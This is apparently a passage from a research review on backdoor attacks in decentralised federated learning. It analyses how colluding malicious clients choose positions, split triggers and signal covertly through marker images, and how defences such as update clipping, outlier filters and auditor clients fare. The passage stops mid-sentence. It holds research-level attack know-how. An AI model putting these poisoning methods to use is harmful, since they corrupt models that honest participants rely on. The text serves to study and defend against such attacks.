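This example shows what an attacker gains from coverage. A network has two clusters of ten clients each. Within each cluster, every client exchanges models with every other client, and a single link joins client L in the left cluster to client R in the right. The attacker can compromise two clients.

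L and R have ten neighbours each and all the others have nine, so ranking by degree picks one client in each cluster. But if every client on the right had two fewer links within its cluster, ranking by degree would pick L and another client on the left. MaxSpAN-FL would still tend to separate the attackers, because influence regions contain ten clients here and each cluster roughly fills one.

Now compare L and another left-hand client with L and R, on the original graph. The assumptions are those of the earlier chain, with attackers at a backdoor level of 1 and 10% removal per round. An honest client on the left averages ten models. If two of them are malicious, its level settles where

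$$x = 0.9 \cdot \frac{2 + 8x}{10}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x \approx 0.64$$

With one malicious client in the cluster, the 2 becomes 1 and the 8 becomes 9, and the level is 0.47. The full results are:

| | Both attackers on the left | One in each cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Final level, honest clients on the left | 64% | 47% |
| Final level, R | 14% | malicious |
| Final level, other clients on the right | 7% | 47% |
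| Average over honest clients | 33% | 47% |
| **If honest training removes nothing:** | | |
| Rounds to reach half strength on the left | 4 | 7 |
| Rounds to reach half strength on the right, except R | 77 | 7 |

Honest clients still settle at about 47% if the attacker compromises one ordinary client in each cluster instead, so the second placement's advantage doesn't come from controlling the ends of the link.

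Whether to separate the attackers depends on the backdoor level a model must exceed for the trigger to work. If the threshold is 30%, two attackers on the left succeed with eight of the 18 honest clients, while one in each cluster succeeds with all 18. If it is 55%, two on the left still succeed with eight, but separated attackers succeed with none. An attacker with a weak backdoor or a small budget may do better to concentrate on one part of the network.

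Aggregation rules can make the link even harder to cross. He et al. trained models on a similar graph, with two fully connected groups joined by a link. When the groups had different data, two robust rules, the geometric median and the trimmed mean, discarded the models sent across the link. An attacker confined to one group might then never reach the other, however long training lasts.

### Speed, reach or final success

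In the two-cluster example, a map of the network only makes the backdoor spread faster if honest training removes none of it. If training does remove some, the map also affects which clients the backdoor reaches and how strong it finally becomes. Gabrielli and Tolomei stopped their experiments after 30 rounds, so the large differences they found could be in speed or in the final result. Their formula suggests that some are differences in speed, because it gives a well-placed attacker only a head start. Running the same attacks for several hundred rounds would show whether random placement catches up, as it did with the boosted updates of Syros and colleagues.

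Even a head start can decide whether the attack succeeds if training ends early or someone discovers the attacker. Biswas and colleagues found that a backdoor from a single client stayed in the network for many rounds after the client stopped sending poisoned models, so an attacker that expects to be caught after, say, 20 rounds has good reason to choose its position carefully.

Attackers can find hubs with a rough map of the network, but to spread themselves apart they need to know distances, and a few false links can make two distant clients look close. Outdated maps cause similar problems. Piaseczny and colleagues had attackers choose their positions, then removed some clients and links before training. On geometric graphs, spread-out attackers kept their advantage, but it shrank as more of the network failed. On sparse scale-free graphs, random placement, which needs no map, ended up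 doing the most damage in three of the four settings.

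## What it means for malicious clients to collude

An attacker that spreads its clients across a network has to plan their positions together, which is a form of collusion even if the clients never exchange a message once training starts. Papers on backdoors often refer to "the attacker" in the singular, or to clients that "collude", without specifying how much contact the clients have.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on server-based federated learning, describes collusion more explicitly than most papers. Its malicious clients can share model updates and triggers, and the software gives them all access to a common object that keeps their resources synchronised. A simulation can provide this exchange directly, but clients in a real network would need a side channel, a means of contact outside the training protocol, and messages about the current round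 would have to arrive before it ends.

Collusion can be divided into five degrees:

| Degree | What the malicious clients share | What this adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different goals | Nothing | Nothing, and they may undo each other's work | Nothing |
| Common goal, no contact | A target, perhaps a trigger they all found in public | Poisoned updates that add up | No messages, but no way to divide the work |
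| Agreed plan | Trigger, target, timing and roles, fixed before training | Division of labour | Contact before training, and no way to react later |
| Live side channel | Also whatever they report during training | Measurements and changes of plan | Repeated messages that someone might notice |
| Single controller | Everything any of them sees | A joint view and jointly designed updates | Heavy traffic, and one discovery can expose them all |

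### Different goals, or the same goal by chance

Suppose two attackers use the same sticker on a road sign as their trigger, but one wants the model to classify the sign as a stop sign and the other as a speed limit. If a server maintains a single global model, at most one of them can succeed on a given image, because the model gives each image only one label. Without a server, each attacker can succeed on clients near its own. In the long chain from the section on how backdoors spread, with 10% removal per round, a client three hops from one attacker and seven from the other would have the nearer attacker's backdoor at a level of 18% and the farther one's at 2%.

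If the triggers differ, both backdoors can exist in the same model, but they still compete for its capacity. Lian and colleagues call this interference. They describe an attack, DMBA, that gives its clients different triggers and targets, but those clients follow a common plan, so they aren't rivals. Another attack, SSRDBA, allows for clients that join a plan and then refuse to cooperate. Researchers rarely compare such attacks with the same number of attackers pursuing a single target, so it is hard to tell how much conflicting goals reduce the attackers' success.

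Attackers with the same goal can help each other without knowing it. Two people might copy the same trigger and target from a published attack, and an honest client linked to both would then receive two models poisoned with the same backdoor. The malicious clients in Gabrielli and Tolomei's experiments leave out each other's models when they aggregate, but these two attackers couldn't do that because neither could recognise the other.

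### What a plan can do without further contact

Malicious clients can agree in advance on the trigger, the target, the poisoning ratio and the round in which to start. They can also share a random seed, so that they all make the same "random" choices later without exchanging messages. Once the clients are in place, the boosted attack by Syros and colleagues needs little more than such a plan, because each client follows the same procedure.

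Colluding clients' plans are vulnerable to dropouts. If four clients each train on a different piece of a trigger and one drops out, nobody trains on its piece. SSRDBA reduces this risk by giving each piece to more than one client. For example, if four clients each hold a different pair of adjacent pieces out of four, any three still hold the whole trigger. FCBA instead gives every possible incomplete combination of four pieces to a different client, which takes 14 clients.

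### What live contact adds

A live side channel lets malicious clients act on what the others have just seen. Pasquini and colleagues' method for bypassing secure aggregation depends on this, because one client has to tell another which sum it received before they can subtract one sum from the other. Dao and colleagues note that some attacks keep adjusting the trigger during training, so the clients need to stay in contact to use the same version. In one of these attacks, IBA, clients train a trigger generator until it reaches a set success rate, and this training could delay the whole round.

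A single controller that receives everything its clients see knows more than any one of them. On the regular graph with 20 clients and ten neighbours each, one malicious client has 11 models, including its own, and can list 10 of the 100 links. Three that pool what they see have 18.5 models and can list 28.4 links on average. They can also learn how close together they are, which none of them could see alone. If two of them share a neighbour, for instance, they are at most two hops apart.

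Pooling models takes far more traffic than pooling neighbour lists or reporting how well a trigger works, which takes a few bytes. Dao and colleagues use models with up to 20 million parameters, or about 80 megabytes per model at four bytes per parameter. On the regular graph, three malicious clients receive a total of 30 models per round, so forwarding them all would take up to 2.4 gigabytes per round.

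The controller can also design its clients' updates together. Lian and colleagues describe an attack that makes each update smaller while keeping their sum the same. In two dimensions, the updates (5, 4) and (5, −4) add up to (10, 0) and have a length of 6.4 each. Two updates of (5, 0) have the same sum but a length of 5 each, so they may get past a filter that looks for large updates.

Malicious clients can collude by hiding something that appears only in the sum of their updates. This works well against a server that adds up all the updates. On a graph, something hidden this way by three malicious clients appears only at honest clients linked to all three. If the three are placed at random, 12% of honest clients on the regular graph are linked to all of them, and no honest clients on a ring are.

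### One trigger in four pieces

The best-known attack that divides work between malicious clients is the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) designed for federated learning with a server. The attacker splits a trigger into pieces, gives each malicious client one piece to train on, and uses the whole trigger on the finished model. The clients need an agreed plan but no contact during training.

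The image experiments have 100 clients, four of them malicious, and ten clients take part in each round. For handwritten digits, the trigger is four white bars near the top left corner, each four pixels long, and the target is the digit 2. Another experiment, on loan records, treats 51 US states (as the dataset counts them) as clients, with three attackers who each alter two entries in a record.

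Xie and colleagues compare this with a single client that trains on the whole trigger. They claim three advantages for DBA:

- **It succeeds more often.** When the attackers poisoned every round, DBA had the higher ASR on all four datasets.
- **It lasts longer.** In another test, each attacker sent one greatly enlarged update and then stopped. On handwritten digits, ASR 50 rounds later was 89% for DBA and 21% for the single client.
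- **It is harder to filter out.** Under the similarity-based defence FoolsGold, DBA reached 91.6% on the digits by round 30 and the single client 2.9%.

They kept the number of trigger pixels about the same in both attacks, but the number of attackers differed. When the attackers poisoned every round, DBA supplied four of the ten updates and the single client supplied one. In the test with enlarged updates, DBA injected four times and the single client once. The FoolsGold result may also reflect the number of attackers. On the digits, FoolsGold gave each of the four DBA clients a weight of about 1, the same as the single client, so DBA had nearly four times the total weight.

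An appendix reports a fairer comparison, in which the single client injects as often as DBA but with a correspondingly smaller share of poisoned examples each time. DBA did better on the loan and digit datasets and worse on the photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Xie and colleagues object that this favours the single client, which may attack several times while each DBA client attacks once. When they instead kept the share of poisoned examples the same and used less data per injection, DBA lasted longer on all three image datasets.

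### DBA without a server

A server combines all the pieces of the trigger in one global model, but on a graph, a client far from one of the attackers may receive very little of that attacker's piece. This would explain why DBA did so much worse with unevenly placed attackers in the CIFAR-10 tests by Liu and colleagues. Their attackers can't move, so they adapt how they divide the trigger.

The attackers first estimate how far apart they are. Each attacker $i$ picks a marker image $z^i$ that doesn't belong to any class in the task, such as a shark when the task is CIFAR-10. It then trains its model to give the marker an arbitrary label, for example "ship", while still learning from clean examples, as it would for a backdoor.

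As models pass from neighbour to neighbour, other clients' models also start to see the shark as a ship, but less strongly the further away they are. Every other attacker $j$ records how strongly its own model gives this answer, epoch by epoch, for the first 100 epochs. This gives a sequence $s_{ij}$, and attacker $i$ records a sequence $s_{ii}$ for its own model. A small neural network $G$ for sequences, an LSTM, turns the difference into a distance in hops:

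$$\hat d_{ij} = G(s_{ii} - s_{ij})$$

Each attacker has its own marker, so the measurements don't interfere. The K-means algorithm then groups attackers that seem close together. Each group splits the trigger among its members, who swap the pieces at random every round.

Liu and colleagues tested the distance estimates on rings and grids, repeating each experiment 20 times. The error grew with distance, because a faint marker is hard to tell from no marker. The error was smaller under Swift, a decentralised protocol in which clients don't wait for one another, than under DSGD, in which clients average their models in step. The researchers attribute the smaller error to faster mixing of models under Swift.

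The attack used 40 clients. Ten were malicious, placed at random positions and divided into three groups. The table also includes two defences from server-based learning, which Liu and colleagues had each client run for itself. FLIP reconstructs likely triggers and trains the model to ignore them, and FedGame reduces the weight of suspicious models. The figures without a defence are for a ring network.

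| ASR | Plain DBA | Whole trigger | Pieces shared out within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGD | 71.2% | 76.4% | 83.1% |
| DSGD with FLIP | 67.9% | 68.8% | 78.7% |
| DSGD with FedGame | 64.6% | 64.7% | 80.5% |
| Swift | 65.6% | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| Swift with FLIP | 43.1% | 69.9% | 78.3% |
| Swift with FedGame | 58.7% | 72.8% | 77.9% |

Plain DBA did worse than the whole trigger in every row, whereas Xie and colleagues found the reverse with a server. Splitting the trigger within groups did best throughout, beating the whole trigger by 1.9 to 15.8 points. On a clique ring, a ring of small groups whose members are all linked to each other, this method reached 89.3% under Swift.

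The smallest leads may be due to chance, since Liu and colleagues don't report how much ASR varied between runs. The number of groups also matters. Under Swift on the ring, ASR was 78.9% with two groups, 80.1% with three, 81.8% with four and 75.2% with five, which was lower than with the whole trigger.

### What the groups contribute

The attack by Liu and colleagues differs from plain DBA in three ways. Each piece of the trigger is larger, because three or four attackers share a trigger instead of ten. The attackers swap pieces, so over many rounds each of them trains on all of its group's pieces. And the groups consist of attackers that seem close together. Only this grouping requires an estimate of distance, but the experiments don't separate its effect from those of the other two changes.

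The small size of the pieces could explain much of plain DBA's poor result. Xie and colleagues' trigger for handwritten digits has 16 pixels, so if ten attackers split it evenly, each gets fewer than two. Xie and colleagues found that DBA did badly on digits when each piece was one pixel wide, and Liu and colleagues saw ASR rise as they enlarged the pieces from one to four pixels.

A test of whether distance matters would form the groups at random and keep everything else the same. Some indirect evidence suggests that accurate distance estimates aren't essential. Liu and colleagues varied the graph and the number of clients to produce larger errors in the estimates, and the attack still beat plain DBA at the largest error they observed. This would make sense if most of the attack's advantage came from the bigger pieces or the swapping.

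The better result with evenly spaced attackers also suggests that DBA can work on a graph when a model learns only a few pieces of the trigger. The simplified model with 10% removal can be applied to a ring of 40 with ten attackers at equal distances, each with its own piece. An honest client next to an attacker then has that attacker's piece at a level of 57%, the next nearest attacker's piece at 18%, and the other eight at 6% or less. If a model had to learn all ten pieces before the trigger worked, evenly spaced attackers should fail too, but they do fairly well.

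### Do these attackers really know only their neighbours?

Liu and colleagues assume that malicious clients know only their neighbours and have no information about the other attackers, including their positions. But they also write that attackers can communicate to agree on the marker images and the target label. The two statements are compatible if attackers can communicate without knowing each other's positions, though this communication still goes well beyond a local view of the network.

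Before training, each attacker needs a list of all the attackers and their markers. After 100 epochs, the attackers have to share their measurements, because no single attacker has the distances between all the others. They could derive every swap of pieces from a shared random seed instead of arranging each one by message. So the attack needs an agreed plan and at least one exchange of messages during training.

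Attackers who can exchange messages could also compare lists of neighbours, provided that clients have recognisable names or addresses. This would reveal distances of one or two hops exactly, without any markers. With ten attackers at random positions on a ring of 40, the next attacker is one hop away in 23% of cases and two hops away in 18%. The closest attackers matter most for forming groups. The markers are useful for longer distances, although their estimates are less accurate there.

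Attackers without a side channel could still use the markers to send messages. One attacker can train its model to classify the shark as a ship or a truck, and another can check some rounds later which label its own model gives. Liu and colleagues don't propose this method, which would be slow and would fail over long distances, but a ban on outside contact doesn't necessarily stop attackers from communicating.

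To train the predictor, the attackers need example networks in which they know the true distances, so they have to run their own decentralised training. How fast a marker fades depends on the graph, the protocol and the honest clients' training, so the attackers must know enough about all three to make the examples resemble the real network. In the simplified chain, a marker at 18% of full strength is three hops away if honest training removes 10% per round, but about ten hops away if it removes 1%.

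A predictor trained on the wrong kind of network might still put the attackers in the right groups. If it doubles every distance it predicts, for example, the nearest attackers remain the nearest. For the same reason, the attackers might be able to group themselves without a trained predictor, by comparing the raw sequences. Liu and colleagues don't test this simpler method.

They report that the extra steps take about 5% as long as training. With 40 clients, the steps take 9 minutes, compared with three hours for 2,000 epochs of training, and with 100 clients they take 32 minutes, compared with 11 hours. These figures cover only computing time, and a real attacker would also have to set up contact between its clients and keep it hidden.

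### The same attackers with the whole trigger

Comparing four attackers that hold one piece each with a single attacker that holds the whole trigger mixes two effects:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{ASR}_{4,\,\text{pieces}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{1,\,\text{whole}}}_{\text{the usual comparison}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{ASR}_{4,\,\text{whole}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{1,\,\text{whole}}}_{\text{more attackers}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{ASR}_{4,\,\text{pieces}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{4,\,\text{whole}}}_{\text{splitting}}$$

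None of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed measured the last term on its own. In one of them, Liu and colleagues don't state whether all ten attackers carried the whole trigger in the comparison. If fewer did, some of the grouped attack's lead comes from having more attackers.

Lian and colleagues then measured both terms in 875 runs. A server trains 100 clients with uneven data and samples ten of them per round. In most runs, the malicious clients are active for 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds of honest training. Each comparison uses the same clients, data and sampling order, so only the number of attackers or how the trigger is divided changes.

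Adding attackers raised ASR in every comparison, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 points. The largest gain came from using 14 attackers instead of one, while using four instead of one raised ASR by up to 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when training length was tuned equally for the split and whole triggers. On some small networks, the split trigger's ASR was up to 56 points lower with two passes over the data, which were too few to learn the pieces, but it caught up with up to six passes.

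Whether the split helped depended on where the pieces were in the image. Xie and colleagues put them a few pixels apart. Lian and colleagues also tried one piece in each corner:

| Split minus whole trigger, after 100 honest rounds | Pieces close together | Pieces in the corners |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −16.5 | +10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale, ResNet-18 | −7.0 | +18.5 |
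| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | −1.3 | +2.6 |

(ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are standard image-recognition networks.) This contradicts Xie and colleagues, who found that pieces in the corners did badly on all their image datasets. But Xie and colleagues used enlarged updates, which Lian and colleagues did not use in their corner tests. Liu and colleagues found that the gap between pieces made little difference. There is no general rule yet about the best layout.

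Lian and colleagues also repeated Xie and colleagues' test with enlarged updates on CIFAR-10. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger kept 8.5 points more ASR than the single attacker, which confirms the original finding. But the same four attackers kept 22.8 points more than the single attacker when they used the whole trigger, so splitting it lowered their ASR by about 14 points. A single attacker that injected four times came within 6.1 points of the four with the whole trigger, so DBA's advantage in this test came from injecting four times.

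The models didn't learn to require all the pieces of the trigger, either. In models trained on separate pieces, the most effective piece alone typically reached 86% of the whole trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. This fits the result with evenly spaced attackers on a graph, where each honest client receives only a few of the pieces at any appreciable strength.

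Splitting the trigger also did not make the attack harder to filter out. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, three defences that reject or downweight suspicious updates left the whole trigger at an ASR of 9% to 28% and the split one at 3% to 9%. Among the defences that repair a finished model, only Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it, was less effective against the split trigger. It left the corner pieces at an ASR of 58% and the whole trigger at 35%.

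Each comparison uses only five pairs of runs, and Lian and colleagues planned the corner tests after seeing the main results. The finding about numbers is much better supported than the one about corners, because it held in every pair across several datasets and networks. It also agrees with a comparison by Dao and colleagues, cited by Lian and colleagues, in which the split trigger did worse with equal shares of malicious clients.

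### Cooperation and numbers on a graph

All of these runs used a central server, so the size of either effect on a graph is unknown. Extra attackers probably matter at least as much on a graph, because they can send updates directly to more honest clients as well as increase the malicious share of the weight in aggregation. On a ring of 40 clients, one attacker has two honest neighbours, while ten attackers at random positions have about 14 in total.

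The effect of splitting a trigger among colluding clients is harder to predict. A server mixes all the pieces into one model, whereas distant clients on a graph receive different pieces at different strengths. This may weaken the attack only slightly if any single piece can set off the backdoor, but if several pieces are needed, splitting the trigger could weaken the attack far more on a sparse graph than with a server.

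Testing four versions of the attack in Liu and colleagues' set-up could settle this. The same ten attackers, at the same positions, would use in turn the whole trigger, fixed pieces of it, pieces swapped within random groups, and pieces swapped within groups based on true distances. The difference between the last two would show what the attackers gain from knowing where they are. Repeating the test with markers instead of true distances would show how much of that gain they can get in practice.

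So far, the clearest gain from cooperation on a graph comes from attackers choosing their positions together. Gabrielli and Tolomei's tests showed this gain when attackers were spread out and their number was held fixed. Attackers who can choose their positions can agree on them before training and don't need a side channel afterwards.

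## How the assumed attacker changes the results for defences

How much an attacker gains from its knowledge, positions and cooperation also depends on what honest clients do with the models they receive. Each honest client has to judge its neighbours alone, with much less information than a server would have. In Bouchiha and colleagues' default network of 20 clients with ten neighbours each, a client sees ten models besides its own. It doesn't know which or how many of its neighbours are malicious, or what kind of attack to look for.

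### Why an honest client is a weak judge

A client that is very good at spotting suspicious models still needs to know how many to reject. Suppose three of the 20 clients are malicious, at random positions, and their models always look the most suspicious. Each honest client discards the two most suspicious models it receives. About 46% of honest clients have fewer than two malicious neighbours, so they discard at least one honest model every round. Another 12% have three, so they accept one malicious model. A server that knew the total could discard exactly three models each round.

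Many defences compare incoming models with the client's own, which may already be contaminated. For example, if each model were a single number, an honest client at 0 might reject any model more than 3 away, including a malicious one at 4. Its honest neighbours have malicious neighbours of their own and have drifted to 2. The client accepts their models, gives them half the weight and moves to 1. The malicious model at 4 is now within range, so the client accepts it in the next round. Bouchiha and colleagues give two reasons why defences do worse without a server. Clients' own models become contaminated in this way, and each client has few models to compare.

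Testing the models on clean data doesn't help much against backdoors, because a backdoored model does well on that data. UBAR, a defence for decentralised learning, uses such a test as a second filter, and Bouchiha and colleagues found that this filter added little protection against backdoors.

### What each kind of defence assumes

The simplest defence is to limit the size of updates. If $\|u\|$ is the length of an update $u$ and $C$ is the limit, the client replaces the update with

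$$u' = \frac{u}{\max(1,\ \|u\|/C)}$$

which leaves small updates alone and shrinks larger ones to length $C$. This assumes that the attacker depends on unusually large updates. It does little against an attacker that plants its backdoor gradually with updates of ordinary size.

A client can also discard outliers, either whole models that lie far from the rest or the highest and lowest values of each parameter. This assumes that malicious neighbours are a minority and that their models stand out. It also assumes that honest models resemble one another, which is less true when data is unevenly distributed across clients. The guarantees for these rules hold only if the number of malicious neighbours per honest client is limited, as in the F-local condition.

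BALANCE, a defence by Fang and colleagues, accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the client's own. In principle this works even if most neighbours are malicious, but it assumes that the client's own model is clean and that a harmful model can't be close to it. ABALANCE, an adaptation by Bouchiha and colleagues, sets the limit at the median of the distances the client observes, plus a margin for how much they vary, and the limit can only tighten from one round to the next. If the distances are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12, the median is 5 and the margin is 1, so before any tightening the client accepts everything up to 6. Using the median brings back the need for an honest majority, at least at the start, because a malicious majority would determine it.

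### Two limits on the size of updates

Syros and colleagues first tried a single limit for every update, including the client's own. With a limit of 0.05, the models didn't learn at all. A limit of 0.25 cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 40% but also reduced accuracy a lot, and with limits of 0.5 and 1 the ASR rose back towards 100%.

They then used two limits, 0.1 for neighbours' updates and 1 for the client's own. On handwritten digits, with six of 60 clients malicious, the attack success rate was 0 and accuracy was 96% after 200 rounds. With moderately uneven data and three malicious clients, the attack success rate fell to 0 within 100 rounds, though accuracy rose more slowly.

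This works because the two limits shrink the malicious update relative to the client's own. For example, a client might have 12 neighbours, one of them malicious. Honest updates, including the client's own, have a length of 1, and the malicious client boosts its update to 10. Without limits, the malicious update makes up 45% of the combined length of 22, and the client's own update makes up 4.5%. With both limits, the combined length falls to 2.2, of which the malicious update makes up 4.5% and the client's own 45%. Honest neighbours lose influence too, so the client learns less from the network. Syros and colleagues don't report how accurate a client would be if it trained alone.

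The attacker in these tests knows the layout of the whole network and picks its clients by PageRank, but it keeps boosting its updates even though the limit cancels the boost. Syros and colleagues leave an attacker that knows the defence to future work. Such an attacker might, for example, use its whole allowance of 0.1 for the backdoor and leave the main task to the honest clients.

One test on CIFAR-10 used an attack without boosting. One client in 30 was malicious and poisoned 0.5% of its data. The defence contained the attack within 200 rounds, although tighter clipping limits lowered accuracy more. The defence stayed off for roughly the first 50 rounds because clipping from the start can prevent the clients' models from converging on a common starting point. An attacker that knew this could concentrate its efforts on those rounds.

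A bachelor's thesis provides an outside test. Donev (2025), in *Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models*, used 16 clients with three neighbours each. Three were malicious, knew only their own neighbours, and had agreed on a trigger and a target. To protect privacy, each client sent each neighbour only a third of its model. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.1 on neighbours' updates:

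| | Even data: ASR | Even data: accuracy | Uneven data: ASR | Uneven data: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 85.1% | 72.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Attack, with the limit | 20.8% | 57.1% | 23.1% | 42.0% |
| No attack, with the limit | 7.0% | 57.3% | 7.0% | 43.8% |

The limit stopped most of the attack but lowered accuracy by 16 to 21 points compared with no defence, and nearly all of that loss occurred even without an attacker. The attacker with only a local view kept an ASR of about 21%, whereas the one with a full map of the network in Syros and colleagues ended with an ASR of 0. The set-ups differ too much to attribute this gap to the attackers. In Donev's protocol, for instance, a client may average a number in its model with only one neighbour's value, which gives a malicious neighbour half the weight for that number. A neighbour's typical weight in the network of Syros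 and colleagues is 1/13.

### An attacker that knows the defence

Knowing the defence can matter more to an attacker than knowing the graph. Feng and Stiller's cough attack got past Krum only after its malicious clients shrank their updates, and that change made it fail against the other aggregation rules. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this kind of adaptation for federated learning with a server. They describe an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one.

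Size limits and outlier filters work against large deviations. Another type of defence repairs the model afterwards by training it a little more on clean data, and this works against small ones. If the filter reliably stops everything above $\delta_1$ and the repair removes everything below $\delta_2$, an attacker can succeed only in between:

$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

A defence that uses only filtering or only repair leaves one side of this range open. Fenaux and colleagues exploit such gaps with an attacker that knows the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. This attacker broke 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and some with just one. Their best combinations of filtering and repair held in every setting they tested, which is strong experimental evidence but does not prove that no attack could succeed.

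The tests assume such a well-informed attacker because a defence that withstands it should also withstand attackers that know less. A defence that fails may still be good enough against a real intruder. For example, on a sparse graph, an attacker with a local view couldn't see most of the honest updates. Repairing a model also requires clean data. The server in the tests has 2,000 clean examples, slightly fewer than the average client. In a decentralised network, each client could use its own data, but the tests don't cover that case, and a client with very uneven data might damage its model by trying to repair it.

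### Thirteen defences against an attacker without a map

Bouchiha and colleagues test a much less informed attacker. It controls three of the 20 clients (15%) and doesn't know the network's graph, though it knows its own clients' aggregation rule and settings. The researchers test 13 defences, of which eight come from server-based learning and are run by each client for itself, and five are for decentralised learning, including their own ABALANCE. They leave out defences that need a shared clean dataset or that repair the model after training.

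They ran three attacks against every defence, active from round 30 to round 60. The strongest optimises its trigger during training. The table shows its ASR at the worst-hit honest client:

| Defence | Main idea | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven data | Traffic signs, even data | Traffic signs, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-Clip | Limits size | 78.5% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 74.6% |
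| Weak-DP | Limits size, adds noise | 80.0% | 87.0% | 84.4% | 80.4% |
| SCCLIP | Limits distance from own model | 80.9% | 81.0% | 58.8% | 86.6% |
| Trim | Drops extreme values | 81.0% | 87.0% | 66.7% | 66.4% |
| M-Krum | Discards outliers | 77.5% | 79.3% | 4.6% | 84.1% |
| MMAD | Discards outliers | 69.1% | 76.9% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSight | Discards outliers | 67.7% | 78.2% | 49.7% | 55.4% |
| SPP | Discards outliers | 94.5% | 93.8% | 29.1% | 39.7% |
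| FLAME | Discards outliers, limits size, adds noise | 87.4% | 88.2% | 10.0% | 67.9% |
| DFL-Dual | Groups similar models | 75.7% | 81.7% | 4.4% | 76.5% |
| UBAR | Accepts close models, then checks errors | 72.3% | 80.7% | 4.6% | 40.2% |
| BALANCE | Accepts close models | 72.7% | 85.7% | 46.5% | 57.1% |
| ABALANCE | Accepts close models, adjusts the limit | 90.4% | 91.2% | 8.2% | 37.0% |

On CIFAR-10, no defence kept the attack's success rate below 67.7%. On traffic signs with evenly distributed data, five defences kept it below 10% and FLAME kept it at 10.0%. When the data was uneven, only three kept it below 50%. The attacker had the same knowledge and number of clients throughout, so only the task and data explain why the rate under M-Krum ranged from 5% to 84%. Bouchiha and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is more vulnerable because models separate its classes less clearly, which gives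 an optimised trigger more to exploit. They don't test this explanation separately.

The choice of attack also mattered, and an attacker that knows less can do more damage than one that knows more if it has a better trigger. Across the 13 defences and four settings, the strongest attack reached an ASR of at least 50% in 40 of 52 cases. A second attack with an optimised trigger did so in 18 cases, and an attack that hides a fixed trigger in rarely updated weights did so in 11. Fang and colleagues designed BALANCE against an attacker that knows the whole graph and everyone's data but, according to Bouchiha and colleagues, evaluated it only with fixed triggers.

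Some defences appear to have been worse than none. On traffic signs with uneven data, plain averaging had an ASR of 58.4% in what seems to be the same test used for the second attack. Six of the 13 defences had a higher ASR there, up to 89.8% for SCCLIP. A filter can raise the ASR by discarding honest models. If a client has two malicious neighbours out of ten and gives its neighbours' models half the weight, malicious models make up 10% of its new model. If it rejects six honest neighbours, malicious models make up 25%. Pan and Tang also found Krum slightly worse than plain averaging on traffic signs with 30% of clients malicious, although the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

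ABALANCE and FLAME had the lowest attack success rates (ASR) averaged over all attacks and settings, at about 35% and 36%, but neither was reliable across settings. In one test on traffic signs, ABALANCE's ASR rose from 7.4% to 57.6%, almost as high as with no defence, when clients trained on batches of 16 images instead of 32. Results also varied by graph, and only ABALANCE and UBAR suppressed a weaker attack on all six graphs in the benchmark.

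### The same rules with a server

Bouchiha and colleagues tested the fixed-trigger attack with and without a server, on the task of recognising activities from phone sensor data, with 15% of clients malicious. With a server, M-Krum, FLAME and SPP held the attack success rate (ASR) to between 16% and 21%. The backdoor may not have worked at all in those tests, because the task has six classes, and a clean model would have an ASR of about 17% if the test included inputs that already belong to the target class. Without a server, SPP's ASR was close to 100%. M-Krum and FLAME did better but did not fully block the attack, and they were weaker in larger networks.

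Attack success rates against Norm-Clip, Weak-DP and DeepSight, which limit the size of updates, were already moderate to high with a central server, reaching 84%, so removing the server isn't the only reason these defences fail. The measure also somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two settings, because the decentralised figure is for the worst-hit client. SPP's jump from about 20% to nearly 100% is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it shows only that at least one client was badly affected.

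### What a map would add

The failures on CIFAR-10 show that an attacker can do serious harm without knowing the network's layout or choosing its positions. The benchmark doesn't measure how much these advantages would add, because it doesn't test an attacker that has them. The difference would also be hard to detect on its default graph. Every client has ten neighbours, so there are no hubs to compromise, and random positions already give 91% of honest clients a malicious neighbour. The worst-hit client's ASR on CIFAR-10 is so high that better positions could hardly raise it, though they might spread the backdoor to more clients.

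This attacker is weak in some ways, but it knows its clients' defence. Bouchiha and colleagues don't specify whether its clients also have a side channel for sharing the trigger as they optimise it. A useful comparison would run the same attack on a sparse graph with hubs, first from random positions and then from chosen ones, and report the ASR of every honest client under each defence.

### Giving the defender a map

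Pan and Tang (March 2026) use knowledge of the graph for defence. A few clients act as auditors and test their neighbours' models with secret inputs. One test feeds a model meaningless noise. A clean model should have low confidence in any class, whereas a backdoored one may give the attacker's target class with high confidence. Another test slightly disturbs the model's internal representation of an input and measures how much the output changes. A third checks for unusually strong activations when the model processes clean examples.

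Auditors keep a running trust score for each neighbour and average only models from neighbours they trust. All other clients give 50% of the weight to their own model, 45% to neighbouring auditors and 5% to the rest of their neighbours, so each of these clients needs at least one auditor among its neighbours.

The defender has to know enough about the graph to choose the auditors. On a scale-free graph, it scores each client by its number of neighbours and by how many of the shortest paths in the surrounding area run through it. It then picks auditors from the highest score down, skipping any that would cover no new clients. On a regular graph, clients tell their neighbours how many uncovered clients they would cover, and the one that would cover the most becomes an auditor. These calculations use only each client's surroundings, but someone still has to know which method suits the network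 and, on a scale-free graph, compare the scores.

The tests used 20 clients, four of them auditors, and 15 rounds of training. The attacker disguised the size and direction of its updates to get past ordinary filters, but didn't know the secret inputs. With 30% of clients malicious, average ASR was:

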